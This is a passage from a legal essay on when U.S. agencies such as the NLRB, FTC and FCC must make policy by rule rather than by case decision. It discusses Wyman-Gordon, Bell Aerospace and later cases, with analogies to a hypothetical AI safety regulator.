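Harlan thought the difference meant little in practice, and the record supports him, because the Board's officials treated Excelsior as they would have treated a rule. Wyman-Gordon tried to contest the requirement in its own case, but the acting regional director declined to consider its arguments because the Board had already heard similar ones in Excelsior and he was "bound by it". The Board then refused to review his decision, saying that it raised "no substantial issues".

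Harlan also relied on the first Chenery decision, because the Board had based this order mainly on Excelsior, which was invalid. He would have affirmed the First Circuit and held the Board to its old decisions, which required no list, until it went through notice and comment.

Fortas answered in a footnote that sending the case back would be "an idle and useless formality", because nobody could doubt that the Board would demand the list again, and that Chenery did not require a "ping-pong game" between courts and agencies. Leahy defends him, arguing that the Court had upheld the list requirement for the reasons the Board gave in Excelsior, and that the Board would surely give the same reasons again.

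Fortas was very probably right about what the Board would do. But a remand would also have made the Board consider Wyman-Gordon's objections, which nobody had weighed in the company's own case. Young argued, for instance, that giving unions the addresses invaded the workers' privacy. Fortas held that weighing the problems union visits might cause workers was a matter "for the Board and not for this Court". The Board had weighed them only in Excelsior, in which Wyman-Gordon took no part.

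Leahy expected the ruling to push the Board towards rulemaking anyway. Without a rule, the Board would have to spell out every requirement in every election order, which he thought would become cumbersome. But in *Duvernoy & Sons, Inc* (1969), decided after the ruling, the Board needed only a few lines to order an employer to file a voter list. Those lines gave a one-sentence reason and cited both Excelsior and Wyman-Gordon. An agency that can repeat the same lines in every order loses very little by not having a rule, so Black's prediction looks better than Leahy's on this point.

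### Whether a prospective-only standard can be adjudication

Black thought the Board had done nothing unusual. The unions had asked it to set aside two elections because they had not received the lists. The Board agreed that unions ought to have them but thought it unfair to overturn the results of these elections. He saw the new requirement as part of the Board's explanation for rejecting the unions' claim, and so as part of deciding the case.

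He also made the practical argument that an agency cannot know whether a new standard would be fair to the parties until it has worked out what the standard should be. If it concludes at the end of a case that the standard is right but that applying it now would be unfair, then on the plurality's view it must either start again with a rulemaking or apply the standard anyway, just to keep it valid.

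Griswold added that courts also announce standards that apply only to later cases. In England v. Louisiana State Board of Medical Examiners (1964), the Supreme Court set a new requirement but declined to apply it to the parties before it, and nobody accused the Court of making rules. Griswold first told the justices that he knew of no other agency decision like Excelsior, but he corrected himself at the end of the hearing because the government's brief listed several.

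The comparison with courts is imperfect because an agency can issue rules instead of deciding cases, as the second Chenery opinion had noted. The Board had never used notice and comment. Harlan pointed out that an agency delays a standard only when the standard departs sharply from what people expect, which is also when outside comment is most useful. Douglas illustrated the value of comment with federal rules on where to build freeways. Every state governor appeared at the hearing or sent someone, and the government revised the rules.

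On the facts of Excelsior, Harlan and Douglas have the better argument. The difficulty Black describes arises when an agency discovers late in a case that it is making general policy. The Board knew this in April 1965, ten months before it decided Excelsior. Since a notice need not include a draft rule, the Board could arguably have met the notice requirement by printing its three questions in the Federal Register. It would then have had to consider comments from anyone who submitted them.

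It is harder to say whether the letters would have changed anything. The Board's brief called it "extremely unlikely" that they would have taught the Board more. Young's objections suggest what some employers might have written. He saw no need for a list where two to five people were voting. He also said the Board had refused an offer by a company called Teledyne to pay the American Arbitration Association to mail the union's letters. The Board had asked about a similar arrangement in 1965, so it already knew of that idea. The point about tiny workplaces is closer to the kind of detail Peck feared invited briefs would miss.

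When a justice asked Young what he would say if the Board had also applied the requirement to Excelsior, he weakened his case by answering that he would have had "a very much more difficult time". Applying it to Excelsior would also have largely removed the plurality's objection, even though the public would have had no more chance to comment and Excelsior would have lost a victory it had won fairly under the old standard. But Excelsior would then have had a reason to fight the requirement, and could have got into court if the union had won the second vote.

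## NLRB v. Bell Aerospace and the limits on an agency's choice

In *Wyman-Gordon*, six justices objected that the Labor Board had announced a standard without applying it to the companies before it. The Board did apply its new policy in its next big procedural dispute, when it told an aerospace company to bargain with a union of its buyers, whom the Board had treated as part of management since the 1940s. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Board could reconsider the buyers' status without issuing a rule. The Court added that an agency might not have that freedom in some situations, and lower courts have had to work out which ones.

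### The buyers at Wheatfield

In July 1970, a local of the United Automobile Workers asked for an election among the 25 buyers at Bell Aerospace's plant in Wheatfield, New York. The buyers chose outside suppliers, negotiated prices and signed purchase orders of up to $50,000, though orders over $5,000 needed a superior's approval. Friendly (1973), in *Bell Aerospace Company Division of Textron Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the appeals court's opinion, notes that one buyer committed $1,351,983 of the company's credit in 19 months on his own authority.

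The company argued that the buyers were "managerial employees", a category the original labour statute did not mention. The Board had developed this category to keep people who make and carry out management's decisions out of ordinary workers' unions. It usually included buyers because they could commit their employer's credit. By 1956 the Board was saying that Congress had meant to leave everyone "allied with management" outside the Act altogether.

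In a 1970 case about an Arkansas electricity cooperative, the Board changed its mind and held that the Act protected most managerial employees. It relied on that decision when it ordered the election at Wheatfield. The company warned that unionised buyers would favour unionised suppliers, or would have parts made in the plant to create work for fellow union members. The Board dismissed this as conjecture, and the buyers voted for the union by 15 to 9.

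On 12 August 1971, the day the Board certified the union, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled in the Arkansas case and rejected the Board's new reading of the Act. The Board kept that reading, explaining that the Act excluded managers only if their duties included decisions that union membership might compromise. Bell refused to bargain, the Board ordered it to, and the case went to the Second Circuit.

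### Why the Second Circuit wanted a rule

Chief Judge Henry Friendly ruled against the Board on two grounds. One was that Congress had excluded all true managerial employees, so the Board's conflict-of-interest test was wrong. The evidence could have supported a finding that these buyers ranked too low to be managers, but Friendly could not tell whether the Board had made that finding or had applied its mistaken test. Under the first Chenery decision, he had to send the case back.

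Friendly's other ground was that the Board could decide that buyers were not managers, but only by rule, because it had decided the other way so many times. The new policy would affect hundreds of thousands of buyers at tens of thousands of workplaces, and the Board had not even invited outside groups to comment, though it had done so in Excelsior. Friendly thought that if the opinions of six justices in Wyman-Gordon "are to mean anything", they required a rule here.

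Friendly also distinguished unfair labour practice cases from disputes about who may vote in a union election. When a union accuses an employer of an unfair labour practice, the employer has already acted and the Board has to decide whether it broke the law. A dispute about who may vote concerns a future election, so Friendly saw nothing to stop the Board from making a rule first. He gave slightly too little weight to the delay this would cause, since the Wheatfield buyers would have had to wait for their election while the Board collected comments from across the country.

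Friendly admitted that the change did not expose employers to unexpected liability. He wanted a rule because he thought an agency should make sure it has all the available information before abandoning a position it has held for years.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for five justices, agreed with Friendly about the statute and disagreed with him about procedure.

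The Court held that the Act excludes all managerial employees, including those with no role in labour relations. Powell relied on the Board's early decisions, the history of the 1947 amendments to the Act, and more than two decades in which the Board and the courts had read it that way. The Board therefore had to decide again whether these 25 buyers were managers, using the correct test. It could not have adopted its previous test through notice and comment either, because an agency cannot use a rule to give a statute a meaning that Congress ruled out. Justice Byron White and three other justices dissented from this reading of the Act but agreed with Powell that the Board did not need to make a rule.

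On procedure, Powell read the second Chenery decision and Wyman-Gordon as making clear that the Board could announce new principles while deciding a case. He wrote that the choice between a rule and a decision "lies in the first instance within the Board's discretion". He thought Friendly's numbers supported the Board instead. With so many buyers in so many industries, their duties were bound to differ, and he doubted that any general standard would have "more than marginal utility". In his view, the Board had good reason to go slowly and look at what buyers did in each company.

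The Board's history makes this doubtful. For years it had excluded buyers largely on the single ground that they could commit their employer's credit, and Friendly's footnotes list many cases it decided that way. The standard may have been poor, but it was general, and the Board evidently found it useful.

Powell accepted that a rulemaking would have let the Board hear from the rest of industry and labour, but he thought the Board could reasonably expect to learn enough from the case. The buyers and the company, who were "most immediately affected", would have a full hearing. Other employers of buyers would have to wait for their own cases, and by then the Board might have a precedent against them.

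The sentence about discretion is also broader than the question the Court answered. Powell expressly declined to decide whether the Board should have used a rule to adopt its conflict-of-interest test, which would have brought most managers in the country under the Act. The Court rejected that test in any event. He decided only that the Board would not need a rule if it now found that these buyers were not managers.

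An AI regulator could apply Powell's reasoning more easily to some questions than to others. How much testing a filter needs probably depends on the model and on who can use it. Whether the testers must be independent of the developer seems much better suited to a general standard, and "every system is different" would be a weak reason for leaving it to individual approvals.

Powell left three limits on an agency's choice to decide a case instead of making a rule. That choice might sometimes be an abuse of discretion or violate the Act, though he gave no example. People might have relied so heavily on the old decisions that the agency should not reconsider them in a single case. And an agency might try to impose new liability, fines or damages for things people had done in good-faith reliance on what it had told them. Bell had shown none of this, since at worst it would have to bargain from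 then on.

### Five questions about retroactive effect

Courts already had a method for the second and third limits. Two years earlier, in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board*, McGowan (1972), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, had broken Chenery's balancing test into five considerations and applied them to a strike at a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Dallas.

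The strike ended in November 1966. The company had hired permanent replacements for many of the strikers. Under the Board's settled position, an employer could treat a replaced striker like any other job applicant. Over the next few months, 242 jobs opened, and the company filled them through newspaper advertisements and employment agencies. It told the union that former strikers who applied would get "due consideration", but it did not seek them out.

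In June 1968, in a case called Laidlaw, the Board decided that employers must offer such vacancies to replaced strikers. It then applied this to what Coca-Cola had done in 1966 and 1967, ordering the company to reinstate the strikers with back pay and, if necessary, to dismiss the people it had hired instead. McGowan's five considerations worked out like this:

1. Whether the case is the first to raise the question. It was not, because the Board had already announced the new standard in Laidlaw. A party that persuades an agency to change the law ought to benefit from the change, but that reason has much less force in the cases that follow.
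2. Whether the new standard departs abruptly from established practice or fills a gap. It was a clear departure. Chenery was different because the SEC had never had a position on managers' share purchases.
3. How far the party relied on the old standard. The company had followed its lawyers' advice throughout. Its personnel manager testified that he had not told former strikers about vacancies because he did not think the law required it.
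4. How heavy the burden would be. The company would owe each striker the pay lost between the date it should have offered a job and the date it did, in August 1968.
5. How much the statute needs the new standard to apply to the past. The Act protects strikers, and back pay may be necessary when an employer has punished them for striking, as the Board found in Laidlaw. Nothing showed that Coca-Cola had. It had made offers to the strikers soon after Laidlaw came out.

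McGowan refused to enforce reinstatement or back pay for the period before December 1967, when a Supreme Court decision on a similar question gave employers their first real warning. For vacancies after 15 January 1968, he left the remedy to the Board.

He also held that striking this balance is a question of law, on which a court owes the agency no overriding deference. Courts therefore review it more strictly than they review the agency's choice of procedure. After Bell Aerospace, a company that objects to the lack of a rule will usually lose, but a judge will independently review its objection to having to pay for past conduct.

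A party that objects to being judged under a new standard may still lose. A Justice Department brief describes a later case in which an appeals court cited Retail Union and upheld an order to compensate laid-off workers under a standard the Board had newly adopted. The Retail Union factors can also support an agency that decides not to apply a new standard to the parties before it. In *Beneli v. NLRB*, the Board adopted a new standard for accepting arbitrators' decisions but judged Beneli's complaint under the old one. The Ninth Circuit weighed five similar factors and upheld that choice.

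For a developer with a model already on sale, the third and fourth factors would probably matter most. Suppose a regulator had accepted safety cases with one independent testing team, then decided in another developer's proceeding that two were necessary and fined the first developer for the months before that decision. The fined developer would be in roughly Coca-Cola's position. It would be in Bell's position if the regulator only asked it to hire a second team before its next release.

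### When a decision looks like legislation

In *De Niz Robles v. Lynch*, Gorsuch (2015), then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, doubted that anyone could weigh a person's settled expectations against a government's policy interests. He likened the task to comparing the weight of a stone with the length of a line, and offered a presumption instead.

The case concerned two provisions of immigration law that seemed to contradict each other. One let the Attorney General grant lawful residence to people who had entered the country illegally. The other denied residence to people who had entered illegally more than once unless they first spent ten years abroad. In 2005 the Tenth Circuit held that the first provision prevailed. Alfonzo De Niz Robles relied on that ruling and applied for residence in 2007.

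Later that year the Board of Immigration Appeals, which decides immigration cases within the Justice Department, held the opposite in another person's case. Supreme Court precedent at the time required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even over their own earlier rulings, and in 2011 the Tenth Circuit accepted the board's reading. The board then turned De Niz Robles down in 2013 under that reading. If he had known in 2007 that leaving the country was his only route, he could have left then and would have had two years left to wait when the court ruled on his case, instead of the full ten.

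Gorsuch began with the traditional difference between statutes and court decisions. Statutes normally apply only to the future, because legislators make general policy, answer to voters and could otherwise single out people to punish for what they have already done. Court decisions normally apply to the past as well, because someone has to settle disputes about past events, and judges cannot write general policy and do not run for election. He reasoned that the closer an agency comes to legislating, the stronger the case for limiting its decision to future conduct.

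The immigration board had come very close to making a rule, because it could prevail only by first establishing that the statute had no clear answer and then choosing one as a matter of policy. Gorsuch held that courts should presume such a policy applies only to later conduct unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, as the Supreme Court had done for agency rules since Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988). If the presumption didn't apply to case-by-case decisions, agencies would have a reason to avoid making rules.

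He then checked the result against the older tests. None of Chenery's three reasons for proceeding case by case applied. The immigration board could hardly call the problem unforeseeable when a court had already decided it, and the board did not show that it lacked experience or doubted that a general rule would work. The remaining Retail Union factors supported the same conclusion. The government replied that nobody could reasonably have relied on the 2005 ruling, since the conflict in the statute was obvious and another appeals court had already disagreed. The court was not persuaded, and it granted the petition and sent the case back, according to LexisNexis (2015).

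The Tenth Circuit soon applied the ruling to another applicant, Munoz. When the question returned to the court in Gutierrez-Brizuela v. Lynch (2016), Gorsuch said that De Niz Robles controlled. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, called the earlier holding "striking" and expressed surprise that so few people had noticed it.

This exact situation should now be rare, because Loper Bright ended the deference that let an agency overrule a court in this way. The broader reasoning may well still apply where Congress openly leaves a choice to the agency. If a statute required a regulator to approve AI systems that are "safe enough", the first decision to define that phrase with a number would be much the kind of policymaking Gorsuch described.

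If an agency in that position applies its new policy to the party in front of it, a court that follows De Niz Robles may refuse to enforce the decision. If it exempts that party and announces the policy for everyone else, it has done what the Board did in Excelsior. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that Wyman-Gordon condemned agencies for evading rulemaking procedures, and nobody had accused the immigration board of that. An agency that does have to follow those procedures could avoid both problems by making a rule.

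### One car dealer and a whole trade

Powell had given no example of an abuse of discretion, but the Ninth Circuit found one in 1981, in a case about repossessed cars. *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (Goodwin, 1982) explains that when a customer stopped paying, Francis Ford, an Oregon dealership, would repossess the car and credit the customer with its wholesale value. The dealership charged the customer for repairs, overhead and lost profits, then sold the car at retail and kept the difference.

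Most of the industry did the same, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged. In 1975 the FTC had proposed a general rule on credit practices. The next year, while that rule was still pending, it brought cases against Ford, Chrysler, General Motors, their finance companies and some dealers. The national dealers' association asked to take part and was refused. Everyone except Francis Ford settled. The FTC ordered Francis Ford to give customers the best possible price for their cars and to stop charging them for overhead and lost profits.

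Judge Alfred Goodwin set aside the FTC's order against an Oregon dealer. He wrote that an agency may deal with individual violations of existing law by deciding cases, but must issue a rule if it wants to change the law for a whole trade. The FTC said it was only enforcing a provision of Oregon law, but 49 states had the same provision, and no court had ever interpreted it as the FTC did. The FTC had also attached a summary to its order, apparently to show other dealers how the law applied to them.

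This is hard to reconcile with Bell Aerospace. Goodwin quoted Powell's doubt that any "generalized standard" would be useful and took it to mean that the Supreme Court had declined to say when an agency must use a rule, but Powell was talking about a standard for buyers.

The full court voted not to rehear the case. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, pointing out that any decision an agency treats as precedent has general application, so Goodwin's reasoning would condemn the policymaking through individual cases that the Supreme Court had allowed since Chenery. He guessed that some of his colleagues had let the opinion stand because they read it more narrowly. On that reading, the FTC's mistake was to use one dealer's case to impose a policy it had proposed as a rule and was still considering.

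That reading prevailed three years later, with Reinhardt on the panel. *Cities of Anaheim v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Farris, 1984) concerned a policy on electricity prices that the commission had developed through its decisions. When a utility asked to charge more, the commission could delay the increase for up to five months while it investigated. Its policy was to delay the increase for one day if no more than a tenth of it looked excessive. Five California cities that bought power wholesale wanted the full five months, and they cited Ford to argue that an agency must make a rule to adopt any general principle that changes the law.

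Judge Jerome Farris doubted that this stated the law accurately. He held that an agency may announce new principles in its decisions, with two exceptions. It may not impose undue hardship by suddenly changing a policy that people had relied on. It also may not use a decision to get around the procedures for making rules, either by amending a recent rule or by supplanting a rulemaking still under way. The Ford case fell under the second exception. The energy commission, however, had only refined its existing practice, and the cities could get their money back if the new prices proved too high.

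Farris did not overrule Ford, and he also distinguished it because the FTC would have upset a long-standing practice. An industry facing a sudden change could still cite Ford in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several of the leading AI developers are based. It would have the best chance of winning if a regulator proposed a rule on safety cases, met opposition in the comments and then made the same requirement a condition of one company's approval.

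### Fair notice before punishment

Goodwin wrote in Ford that "one of the basic characteristics of law" is that people who might break it can find out what it is. The Ninth Circuit gave that idea more weight in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Hug, 1982). An FTC rule let shops keep copies of product warranties in binders. Shops had to put the binders in each department or somewhere with "ready access", and post signs in prominent places "in the store or department". Montgomery Ward, a chain of about 650 stores, put out binders and signs, but the FTC prosecuted it for not doing enough.

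The FTC decided that a large store needed a set of binders on every floor and a sign in every department that sold products with warranties. Judge Procter Hug asked whether each requirement interpreted the FTC's rule or amended it. An agency can interpret a rule while deciding a case. But if its reading changes the rule so much that a company had inadequate notice of what to do, the agency has amended the rule and must go through notice and comment.

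Hug accepted the requirement to put binders on every floor, though he could not see why crossing a 50,000-square-foot sales floor was less trouble than taking an escalator. The FTC had at least discussed store size when it issued the rule. Hug rejected the requirement to put signs in every department, because the rule said "store or department" and he found no basis for ignoring the word "store."

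The Supreme Court has since enforced fair notice as a constitutional requirement. In 2002 and 2003, Fox broadcast awards shows on which celebrities used isolated swear words, and ABC showed a few seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced in 2004 that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then found that these earlier broadcasts had broken the law, and it fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million. The Court threw out the findings against both networks in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012), a later stage of the dispute that produced the 2009 ruling on changed policies. It held that the FCC had not given the broadcasters fair notice before the programmes aired.

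Fox had paid no fine, but the Court thought the finding alone could damage Fox's reputation and count against it later. The Court did not say that the new policy was unlawful or that the FCC should have adopted it by rule. An agency may therefore satisfy the fair notice requirement with a clear decision in someone else's case, if it publishes that decision before the conduct it wants to punish.

A safety case approval might not meet that condition. Much of the evidence would be confidential, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do it. The agency might therefore publish only its conclusion. Another developer could then learn that the model had passed, but not how many hours of testing had been enough. If the agency later fined that developer for testing too little, it would have to show where the developer could have found the required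 number of hours.

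## The Labor Board's record of making policy by decision, and its critics

Congress gave the Labor Board the power to issue rules in 1935. For half a century the Board used it for little besides its own procedures and three minor rules, from the early 1970s, on whether it would take cases from colleges, symphony orchestras and racetracks. It made nearly all its other policy by deciding cases. Critics say this produced law that changes with the president and rests on thin evidence. The Board's few attempts at larger rules give some idea of how well rulemaking would have worked instead.

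### How a dispute becomes national policy

Estreicher (2009), in *Improving the Administration of the National Labor Relations Act Without Statutory Change*, describes an agency in two parts: a Board with five members at full strength, and an independent General Counsel. The president appoints members for five years, with one term ending each year, and by custom gives his own party no more than three of the seats. An unfair labour practice case usually goes like this:

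1. Someone files a charge. If the General Counsel's staff think it has merit, they prosecute it before an administrative law judge, who hears the witnesses and writes a decision.
2. The losing side asks the Board to review that decision. Panels of three members handle routine cases, and the full Board normally takes any case that might change the law.
3. The Board may invite outsiders to file briefs, as it did in Excelsior, but it does not have to.
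4. The majority writes an opinion that announces the new standard and usually applies it to the parties.
5. The Board's judges and regional staff apply the standard to other employers until a later majority overrules it.

Those other employers can still contest the standard in their own cases, as the Ninth Circuit held in a 1979 hospital decision cited in *The Potential of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (Lubbers, 2010). But most would probably rather follow an opinion than pay for a lawsuit.

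A new president can usually appoint a majority of the Board within a year or so, and that majority can overrule precedent fairly easily. It must explain the change, and by tradition at least three members must vote for it.

In December 2017, shortly before the chairman's term expired, the Board overruled several precedents within days without inviting briefs. One of these precedents set the test for workplace rules that require employees to be civil. According to OnLabor's *The Trump NLRB's Administrative Law Problems*, the dissenters argued that the majority had not adequately explained why the facts behind the old test no longer held.

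### Three answers about company email

Between 2007 and 2019, the Board changed its mind twice about whether workers may use their employer's email system to discuss a union.

In Register-Guard (2007), the Board held by three votes to two that an employer could ban all personal use of its email, including messages about a union. In Purple Communications (2014), it held by three to two that workers who already used the system for their jobs could generally use it for union messages in their own time. In Caesars Entertainment (2019), it voted three to one to let employers ban such messages again in most workplaces. Verdict's *Labor Board Wrongly Rejects Employee Access to Company Email for Organizational Purposes* (2020) reports the 2014 and 2019 votes. Members split along party lines all three times, with Republicans in the majority in 2007 and 2019 and Democrats in 2014.

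The Board invited outside briefs in both of the later cases, so the reversals did not come from a failure to seek outside views. The 2019 majority argued that workers could now reach each other through smartphones and social media, but they could already do so in 2014. The change in the Board's membership explains the result better than any change in the workplace.

Samuel Estreicher, a labour law professor, called this pattern "policy oscillation". A little over three years after Ronald Reagan took office, he complained in Estreicher (1984), *Policy Oscillation at the Labor Board*, that a labour news service was bringing him "a reversal a week". In January 1984, the Board reversed itself within the same case. It had ruled in 1982 that Milwaukee Spring could not move work from a unionised plant to a non-union one while its union contract was in force. After new members arrived, the Board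 asked the appeals court to send the case back, then ruled that the company could move the work.

Estreicher conceded that reversals made up only a modest portion of the Board's decisions. He worried more about their effect on other parties, who have a reason to keep litigating instead of settling if they expect the law to change. More than three decades later, in *NLRB Wrongly Rejects Employee Access to Company Email for Organizational Purposes*, Estreicher and Owens made a similar complaint about the email cases and added that the reversals had reduced the courts' respect for the Board.

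Estreicher's remedy was for the Board to make policy by rule. NYU Law's *Estreicher article referenced in Daily Labor Report* summarises his 1985 article as arguing that the Board could then spend its time applying settled law to routine cases and decide them faster.

### The power that the Board left unused

Critics were asking the Board to make rules well before Reagan became president. In 1961 Cornelius Peck published "The Atrophied Rulemaking Powers of the National Labor Relations Board". The Administrative Conference (ACUS) lists the article among the leading criticisms in its study of the Board, and summarises Peck as saying that case-by-case policymaking harmed the Board's own programme. Merton Bernstein took up the subject in 1970, the year after Wyman-Gordon.

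Critics could point to decisions that read like rules. Leahy cites Peerless Plywood (1953), in which the Board announced "an election rule which will be applied in all election cases". The rule barred employers and unions from making speeches to assembled workers on company time in the last 24 hours before a vote. It did not depend on any facts particular to the plywood company, and the Board could easily have published it as a proposal. Kenneth Kahn, another critic on ACUS's list, argued in 1973 that the Board's decisions on university faculty had produced bad law and might have unintended results.

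David Shapiro extended the argument to agencies in general in the Harvard Law Review in 1965. In 1986 Richard Berg, then general counsel of ACUS, listed the usual reasons for making policy by rule, and Lubbers reproduces his list. It includes wider participation, future effect and control over the agenda. An agency making a rule can choose the subject and the timing instead of waiting for somebody to bring the right case. Once it has settled a question by rule, it does not have to argue the point again with each new party.

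A rule also constrains the agency more than a precedent does. The agency can depart from a precedent by explaining why in a later case, but to change a rule made through notice and comment, it has to go through notice and comment again. Lubbers thought this might appeal to a Labor Board majority that wanted its policies to outlast it, though it would appeal much less to the next majority.

Mark Grunewald, who wrote the ACUS study, listed nine articles that criticised the Board for neglecting rulemaking and one that defended it. This count reflects opinion among law professors more than the effects of the Board's method. The critics' best evidence is the decisions themselves, because in cases like Peerless Plywood the Board gave up public comment and gained none of the usual benefits of looking closely at one set of facts.

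### Standards that the Board applied without stating them

In 1995 Joan Flynn made a different charge, that the Board often concealed its policies in its findings of fact. Hayes (2002) sets out Flynn's examples in *After "Hiding the Ball" Is Over*.

An employer could lawfully stop dealing with a union if it had a reasonable, good-faith doubt that most of its workers still supported the union. Under its stated test, the Board considered all the circumstances, but Flynn read the cases and found that almost no amount of circumstantial evidence was enough. In practice, the employer had to show that a majority had expressly rejected the union, and it could almost never gather such evidence lawfully.

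She found the same gap elsewhere. The Board said it balanced several factors to decide whether union organisers could enter an employer's property, but it almost always let them in. It also said it weighed a long list of facts about each workplace when choosing bargaining units (the groups of workers who vote and negotiate together), but it actually relied on fixed presumptions.

Flynn thought the Board did this because courts defer more readily to an agency's findings of fact than to its policy choices. She approved, because she thought federal judges were mostly unsympathetic to the aims of the labour statute and would have found an openly stated policy easier to strike down.

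Her article ended up helping the other side in Allentown Mack v. NLRB (1998). A truck dealership had polled its workers about their union, and the union lost the vote. The Board ruled that the company had lacked the reasonable doubt required to hold a poll. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, quoted Flynn at length as evidence that the Board's stated standard was not the one it used. He wrote that the Board could openly adopt a stricter standard but could not keep announcing one test and applying another. When it claimed to be finding facts, it had to draw the inferences that "the evidence fairly demands".

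Hayes thought this would let appeals courts overturn almost any Board decision they disliked. His example was Alldata (2001). The Board found that a company had fired a salesman for passing on his colleagues' complaints, while the company said it had fired him for poor sales. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted neither account and decided that the "obvious" reason was that he had proposed a new agreement with one of the company's contractors.

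The opinion does not go as far as Hayes feared, since Scalia still asked only whether a reasonable fact-finder could have reached the Board's conclusion. But Hayes was right to urge the Board to say openly when it was making policy, because courts owe more deference to an acknowledged policy judgement than to a finding that the evidence does not support. Loper Bright has since weakened that deference where the judgement is really a reading of the statute.

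An AI regulator could easily develop the same habit. Suppose it said it weighed all of a developer's evidence, but in practice refused every safety case with fewer than two independent testing teams. A refused developer could use Allentown Mack to argue that the agency was hiding its real standard. But the developer would first have to find the pattern, which would be difficult if the agency kept most of each file confidential.

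### A labour agency that cannot hire economists for economic analysis

Fisk and Malamud (2009), in *The NLRB in Administrative Law Exile*, argue that the Board makes policy without tools that other agencies routinely use, especially expertise in social science, and that its difficulties therefore go beyond its choice of procedure. They want the Board to use that expertise, along with Labor Department data, both to decide cases and to write rules. They also want courts to review the Board as they do other agencies.

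The labour statute is part of the problem. Lubbers points out that since 1947 it has appeared to bar the Board from appointing anyone for "economic analysis". An opponent of the ban compared it to running a mine without a mining engineer. One senator who supported it feared that the Board would decide cases using its own economists' studies, which neither the union nor the company had seen.

The Board has therefore had to guess at how workers behave. It has long treated an employer's promise of new benefits during a union campaign as unlawful interference, and an employer's questioning of workers about the union as coercive. Julius Getman, Stephen Goldberg and Jeanne Herman studied real campaigns and reported in 1976 that such promises had little or no effect on support for unions, and that most workers did not mind the questions. Hayes acknowledges that other scholars attacked their methods,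 so the study does not show that the Board was wrong, only that a researcher could test its assumptions. The parties to a single case have little reason to do so.

Rulemaking would not automatically solve this. A Board without economists would have to rely on whatever data commenters with their own interests chose to send. It would still hear from more people than it does in a case.

### Concrete facts and quick decisions

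The Board defended its practice in its Wyman-Gordon brief, saying that the "cumbersome process of amending formal rules" would keep the law from adapting to changes in industry. Berg listed the advantages of rules but did not think them superior for every purpose. A hearing explores disputed facts more thoroughly and gives the party most affected stronger rights. It also lets an agency try out a conclusion in one case and adjust it in the next. Phillips (2021) makes a similar defence for agencies in general, comparing case-by-case policymaking to the way courts develop the common law and stressing its speed.

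Courts, however, develop the common law slowly and usually treat earlier decisions as binding. The Board didn't refine its email policy that way, because each majority rejected the previous decision. The argument from concrete facts is more persuasive on questions like the one in Bell Aerospace, where the answer depended on the job duties of a particular group of buyers.

The Board's history gives some support to the argument that deciding cases is faster than making rules. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in Communications Workers v. Beck that workers who did not belong to a union could refuse to pay for its activities unrelated to bargaining. The Board proposed a rule to carry out that decision in September 1992 and withdrew it in March 1996, saying it had dealt with many of the issues in recent cases and could settle the rest faster by deciding more cases. But the Board had taken four years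 to propose the rule, so it caused much of the delay itself.

The National Mediation Board, a smaller agency that runs union elections for railway and airline workers, moved much faster. In November 2009 it proposed to count only the votes cast, instead of requiring support from a majority of eligible workers. It held a hearing, received nearly 25,000 comments and issued the final rule about six months after proposing it. Lubbers, who advised the agency on the rule, called the pace "rather remarkably expeditious".

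Grunewald's list includes only one defence of the Board, a 1980 student note by Robert Willmore subtitled "Political Reality Versus Procedural Fairness". The Board met political opposition when it proposed a rule in 1995 on when workers at one site of a company with several locations could form their own bargaining unit, which generally makes it easier for a union to organise them. Congress responded by forbidding the Board to spend money on a final rule, and repeated the ban in each of the next two years' budgets. The Board abandoned the proposal in February 1998, over its chairman's dissent.

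That chairman, William Gould, wrote in *Politics and the Effect on the National Labor Relations Boards* (2015) that legislative interference with the Board had "never been more extensive". The budget ban covered only the rule, so the Board could still decide the same question one employer at a time, with much less attention from Congress. This helps explain why the Board prefers to decide cases, but it is a poor justification because it depends on elected officials not noticing what the Board is doing.

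### The hospital rule

The Board's most successful rulemaking concerned bargaining units in hospitals. After Congress extended the labour statute to non-profit hospitals in 1974, the Board spent years arguing with courts and employers about which groups of hospital workers could have their own units. In July 1987 it proposed to settle the matter by rule.

The Board went further than the Administrative Procedure Act required. It worried that written comments would only repeat the legal arguments it already heard in cases, so it held hearings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco and allowed some cross-examination. Lubbers counted 144 witnesses and 315 written comments in total. After a second round of comments, the Board issued the rule in April 1989. The rule set eight standard units for acute-care hospitals, including separate units for doctors, nurses and guards.

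The American Hospital Association sued, arguing among other things that the statute required the Board to choose units case by case. A trial court blocked the rule, but the appeals court reversed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in American Hospital Association v. NLRB (1991). The Board had written the rule in less than two years and spent two more defending it in court.

In 1991, ACUS reviewed the experiment favorably in its Recommendation 91-5. The Board had collected an "enormous volume" of data that it never saw in its cases, and far more people had taken part than in any single case. ACUS called the result "a model of clarity" in a field that had notably lacked clarity.

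Even so, ACUS did not ask the Board to stop making policy in individual cases. It recommended more rules where the Board needed information the parties to a case would not supply, where many people outside the case had relied on the old policy, or where a rule might settle an area of law that kept changing. It also advised the Board to keep applying its precedents during a rulemaking, unless that would be unfair or inefficient in a particular case.

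The hospital rule is strong evidence that the Board could write a good rule, but it also gives some support to those who defend deciding cases first. By 1987 the Board had handled more than a decade of disputes from very similar workplaces, so it knew which questions kept coming up and which answers had failed. An AI regulator would have no such record when it received its first application, and frontier models may change too quickly for it to learn as much from old applications.

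### The joint-employer rules

The Board's attempts to define a joint employer went less smoothly. Suppose a recycling company uses workers whom a staffing agency hires and pays. If the company counts as a joint employer, it has to bargain with the workers' union. The Board has had to decide whether the company must exercise direct control over the workers to count, or whether indirect control or an unused right to control them can be enough.

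| Date | What happened | Vote | Could indirect or unused control be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | The Board decides Browning-Ferris | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| December 2017 | The Board overrules it in Hy-Brand | 3 to 2 | No |
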